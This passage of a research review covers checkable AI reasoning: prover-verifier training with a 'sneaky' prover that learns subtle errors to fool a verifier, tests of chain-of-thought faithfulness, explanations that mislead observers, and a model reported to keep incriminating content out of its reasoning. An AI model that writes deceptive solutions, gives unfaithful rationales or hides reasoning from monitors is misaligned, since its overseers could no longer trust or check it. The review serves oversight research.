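A robot arm should ideally reveal its goal at once, but written reasoning that opens with "the answer is 5" gives the reader nothing to check. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second score, which is higher when the points at which the small models first succeed are spread evenly through the reasoning. They calculated both scores only from correct reasoning on problems that all the large models had solved, so neither score directly measures whether a reader would notice a mistake. Transfer utility helped predict how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was less useful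 for reasoning that depended on facts.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions whose mistakes a reader could find. They call this property legibility, but "checkability" is a clearer name here because the property concerns whether a solution is correct, not what goal the model is pursuing. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. The researchers gave human checkers 45 seconds per solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the checkers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

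The researchers then trained two models against each other. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions in either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. A verifier, with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, scored how convincing each solution was. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The prover writes a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The verifier learns to score the correct ones higher.
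3. The prover practices both roles. The helpful role earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role earns one for incorrect solutions that do so.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The prover also received a fixed penalty for any solution that was less convincing than average, whether correct or not. The verifier learned from the sneaky solutions of earlier rounds, so the prover had to find subtler errors. In one early solution, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In a later one, it did the arithmetic correctly but multiplied by the wrong number.

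Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at about 60 percent and the other model's at about 80 percent.

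The method also depended on the size of the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The experiments covered only one type of problem and required known answers.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator rewrites its solutions in a checkable form. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model trained in the older way. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this comparison may exaggerate the loss, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

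Later theory also considers mistakes by the checker. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often a person does the check incorrectly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies how a weak verifier can check a powerful model's work with less effort, without assuming that any powerful model is truthful.

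### When the explanation differs from the computation

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver, so the translator can meet this standard with reasoning that the solver never used. Written reasoning differs from motion mainly in being separate from the action it explains. A robot's path is the action itself, so even a feint takes real movement, while a false explanation need not take more effort than a true one. If an agent writes "archiving old files" and then deletes them, a reader can see the mismatch in the log. But if it gives the wrong reason for choosing those files, the log may contain no evidence against it.

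*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer before writing reasons for it. Researchers test for this by checking whether the reasoning mentions a cue known to have influenced the answer. The model may also need to write the text to reach its answer even though the words do not reflect its computation. To test for this, researchers alter the text and see whether performance changes as expected. Finally, the exact wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see, in which case paraphrasing the text should lower performance.

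A more general test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. If A is the observers' accuracy, the score is

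(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

An increase from 75 to 82 percent means that the explanation removed 28 percent of the possible error (0.07 / 0.25). Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent on this measure. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outside observers lack.

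However, between about 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve. Mayne and colleagues provide good evidence that explanations help on average, but a user reading a single explanation cannot easily tell whether it is misleading.

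Faithful reasoning also helps little if people can't understand it. Davies and Bearman propose rating readability separately from faithfulness, on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They note that OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside its agents' reasoning in one incident report, presumably because the original was hard to follow. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5's reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than its earlier models' reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as readable and informative but harder to monitor than past models' reasoning. The companies use different measures, so these statements do not show which model's reasoning is clearest.

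A model can behave better without writing more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. Users of commercial models may see even less of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out several such models because their developers provided only summaries of it.

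### Language models as simulated observers

The studies by Roytburg's and Mayne's groups used language models as readers. In a 2024 test, Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4 overlooked whether the observer could see the robot. They also tried a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It correctly reported that it could not see the blurred robot but did not conclude that the observer could not judge the robot's behavior. GPT-4 also changed its answers when the researchers asked the same question repeatedly, but they had set its randomness to the maximum, so this is weaker evidence of a problem.

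Newer models can be useful observers in some tasks. Mayne and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, predict what other models would do, and explanations from each of 18 models improved those predictions. But the researchers checked the predictions against the models' actual behavior, not against what people would have predicted. Neither this study nor *RoboWorM*, which uses robot videos, repeats the 2024 test, so neither shows whether current models would pass it.

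The prover-verifier experiments provide the best evidence that a model can stand in for people. In them, solutions that were easier for a small model to check also became easier for people to check, but this result depended on the training method. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers warn that this human test was a pilot with design flaws.

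Davies and Bearman recommend calibrating a language model against human ratings before using it to score readability. A robot designer could do the same with people's guesses about a robot's goal.
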